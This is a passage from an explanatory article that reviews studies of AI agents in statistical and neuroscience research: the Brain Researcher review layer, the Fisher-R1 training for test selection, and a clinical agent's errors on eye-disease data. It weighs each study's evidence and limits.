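Afterwards, the team added a check that the scoring rule matches the predicted direction, and a warning whenever the system hands work to a general-purpose agent. These should catch the same mistake next time. The detailed record helped the human reviewer find the fault, but the automated rules covered only problems someone had anticipated.

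This study also didn't test the sealed card. The group had written its hypotheses into its own study protocol, so Chen and colleagues put together the Brain Researcher record after the analysis and labelled it as made afterwards. They demonstrate the seal on a separate example about working memory.

### Two blocked claims and a frozen follow-up

The second group looked for links between brain connectivity and behaviour in a Mexican dataset of 138 people, collected to study cocaine use disorder. It had specified five associations in advance, and none held up when Brain Researcher combined the results of 36 specifications, so all five were rejected. An exploratory search through 70 further combinations also found nothing that survived correction for multiple tests. The review layer blocked any firm conclusion from that search and turned the search into a replication plan. With 138 people, a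 single test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about a third of the time, so these rejections don't rule out real associations.

The third group pooled 21 published studies to compare brain activity during social tasks across cultures. The results suggested differences in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. The review layer blocked this claim for two reasons. Each subgroup had only 6 to 8 entries, below the recommended minimum of 17. The maps also compared trust in Euro-American studies with social cognition in East Asian ones, so the tasks, rather than culture, could have caused the difference.

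Chen and colleagues also let Brain Researcher propose follow-up questions in a study of TRIBE, an AI model that predicts brain responses to video, sound and language. They asked how TRIBE's internal representation of natural sounds changes from early to late processing layers. Brain Researcher compared several pairs of sound categories. The pair with the largest change, tools and voices, gave inconsistent results across sound collections, so the system proposed speech and tools instead. The researcher approved this choice and froze the prediction and analysis before testing new sounds.

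In three new sets of 48 sounds, speech and tools were closer together in the later layers in 11 of 12 comparisons, as predicted. The comparisons reused the same four collections, so they were not independent. Three of four previously unused collections showed the same pattern, but the statistical test was inconclusive (adjusted p = 0.396). Even four out of four would have given p = 1/16, or about 0.06, on a simple test of direction, so this last step needed more collections.

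The follow-up is better evidence than the search that suggested it, because nobody could adjust the prediction to fit the new sounds. It is less clear that Brain Researcher was responsible for the follow-up. The same coding agent also worked on the connectivity and TRIBE questions without Brain Researcher, and it didn't freeze a follow-up study for either. But the instructions, budgets and opportunities to continue differed between the sessions, and Chen and colleagues say the comparison can't establish a cause.

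### How often review misses a flawed claim

Chen and colleagues tested the review layer on 60 cases with known verdicts: 16 invalid claims, 5 valid ones and 39 that should trigger a warning. The layer accepted none of the invalid claims and blocked none of the valid ones.

These numbers are too small to show that errors are rare. When an event hasn't occurred in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n, which here is 3/16, or about 19%. For the five valid claims, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45%. A review layer that wrongly blocked 45% of valid claims would still have about a 5% chance of passing all five.

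The choice of cases matters even more, because the team assembled the collection from textbook scenarios after discovering the mistake in the schizophrenia study. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the test as a check that the rules work as intended, and don't use it to estimate how many flawed claims the system would miss in real research. That estimate would require real analyses whose faults independent experts had already identified. They also didn't measure how much time the system adds to or saves from researchers' work.

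### Training the model instead

Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, trained models to choose better statistical tests, whereas a harness constrains a model from outside. They began with P-Bench, a benchmark of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. In each task, the agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a test, runs it in the statistical language R, and reports a p-value and whether the result is significant at the 0.05 threshold. The answer key comes from rerunning the original expert analysis.

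One task was to test whether tumours with more mutations contain a larger or smaller share of cancer cells. GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values but used linear regression anyway, and those values produced a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant association.

For training, the researchers generated 8,642 artificial tasks from simulations of 27 statistical methods. One simulation compares the response times of two groups of computer servers, where a few requests take extremely long. A rank-based test, which suits such data, gives p = 0.018, while a t-test gives p = 0.07 and leads to the wrong decision.

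The training had two stages. First, two open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, learned to imitate 3,851 successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Then they practised by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task eight times, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. For an attempt in the required format, the reward was

reward = 0.9 × exp(−|z(p) − z(p\*)|) + 0.1 × (1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0)

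Here p is the reported p-value, p\* is the one in the answer key, and z(p) is the standard normal test statistic that would give that p-value, capped at 5. If the correct value is 0.03, an agent that reports 0.06 gets a reward of 0.67 because its p-value is close, even though it makes the wrong decision at the 0.05 threshold. An agent that reports 0.0001 gets only 0.26, despite making the right decision. The agent therefore has little reason to aim merely for the right side of the threshold.

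The table shows average success in a single attempt. The strict score requires the correct decision and a p-value within 0.5 of the answer key on the z scale.

| Model | Easy tasks, decision | Easy tasks, strict | Hard tasks, decision | Hard tasks, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Original 14-billion model | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
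| The same model after training (Fisher-R1) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Training clearly helped Fisher-R1, which is small enough to run on a hospital's or university's own computers, so confidential data can stay there. The claim that it outperforms GPT-5.4 is weaker. Fisher-R1 did better on decisions in the hard tasks but worse in the easy ones, and the strict scores are too close to separate the two models with confidence. Even at the best strict score on hard tasks, about two thirds of attempts failed.

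Much of the improvement came from finishing more tasks. When the smaller model attempted each task once, training reduced the number of attempts that failed for operational reasons from 185 to 36, and the number that used the wrong method from 50 to 29. On tasks with deliberately damaged data, strict success rose only from 12% to 23%.

P-Bench also treats one p-value as correct for each question. Miao, Mu and colleagues chose not to reward a particular method because several may be defensible, but another defensible method will often give a different p-value, and the agent then loses most of the reward. A model trained this way might learn to choose the conventional specification, which would help prevent careless errors but wouldn't show how much the result depends on that choice. The benchmark doesn't test corrections for multiple comparisons or whether an effect is large enough to matter.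 It also gives the agent one hypothesis and no incentive to search for a favourable result, so it can't show whether training reduces selective analysis.

### Where clinical analysis still needed an expert

Wu, Fu and colleagues tested an agent on each stage of a medical study in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026). They used public data on 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for a form of macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Their reference was a published analysis of the same data. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in three modes, from ordinary chat to largely independent work on a computer.

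The agent proposed research questions in nine runs, wrote a plan and carried it out in another nine, and followed a detailed plan from the researchers in a third set of nine. One run in this last group failed completely.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposing questions | 18 questions, with average ratings out of 5 of 4.2 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty |
| Writing a plan | All 9 plans chose the right kind of statistical model |
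| Estimating median times to an outcome | Nearly identical in all 17 completed runs |
| Selecting the eyes to include | 184 eyes missing in 7 of the 9 runs where the agent wrote the plan |
| Building the regression model | A variable that the researchers' plan excluded appeared in all 8 completed runs |
| Checking the model's assumptions | Never done unprompted; done in 17 of 18 runs when asked |
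| Copying results into the text | Accurate in nearly all runs |
| Interpreting the results | 8 of 17 summaries fully satisfactory, 2 with serious errors |

The 184 eyes were missing because a comparison in the code excluded cases exactly on the boundary. All six runs in two of the modes had this mistake, so a researcher who repeated the analysis as a check could have got the same wrong number every time. A detailed plan mostly fixed the problem.

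The plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the regression formula and explained why, but every completed run included it. In the reference analysis, patients reached good vision at a 43% higher rate for every five additional letters they could read on an eye chart at the start (a hazard ratio of 1.434). Four of the eight runs found about the same ratio, while the other four found ratios between 1.22 and 1.26. Wu and colleagues attribute the low values to the extra variable. But the four accurate runs also included it, so the way the agent built it into the model probably mattered too.

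One of the two seriously flawed summaries stated that patients who started with better vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. An error in the agent's code had reversed the direction of this relationship, and the agent treated the implausible result as a discovery. In the other summary, the agent claimed that one drug was better at restoring good vision, which the reference study had not found. A clinician reading the summaries could question either statement, but only someone who read the code could find the cause of the first.

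Better plans didn't reliably lead to better code. The two best plans produced the worst analyses, and the vaguest one produced the most accurate selection of eyes, though nine runs are too few to establish a pattern. Wu and colleagues recommend that an expert check the model formula and patient inclusion rules directly against the plan.

The reference analysis was also imperfect, because it relied on a statistical assumption that several variables violated and treated two eyes of the same patient as independent. The agents repeated both faults, so a run could match the reference exactly and still be wrong. The study tested only one model on one dataset that had already been cleaned, so the failure rates may not apply elsewhere.

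The assumption checks are the clearest case for building rules into a harness. The agent could run them but never did until somebody asked, and a harness can prompt it every time. A harness could also compare the variables in the formula with those in the plan. Neither rule would detect that the plan itself treats two eyes of one patient as independent. An expert would have to think of adding a check for that.
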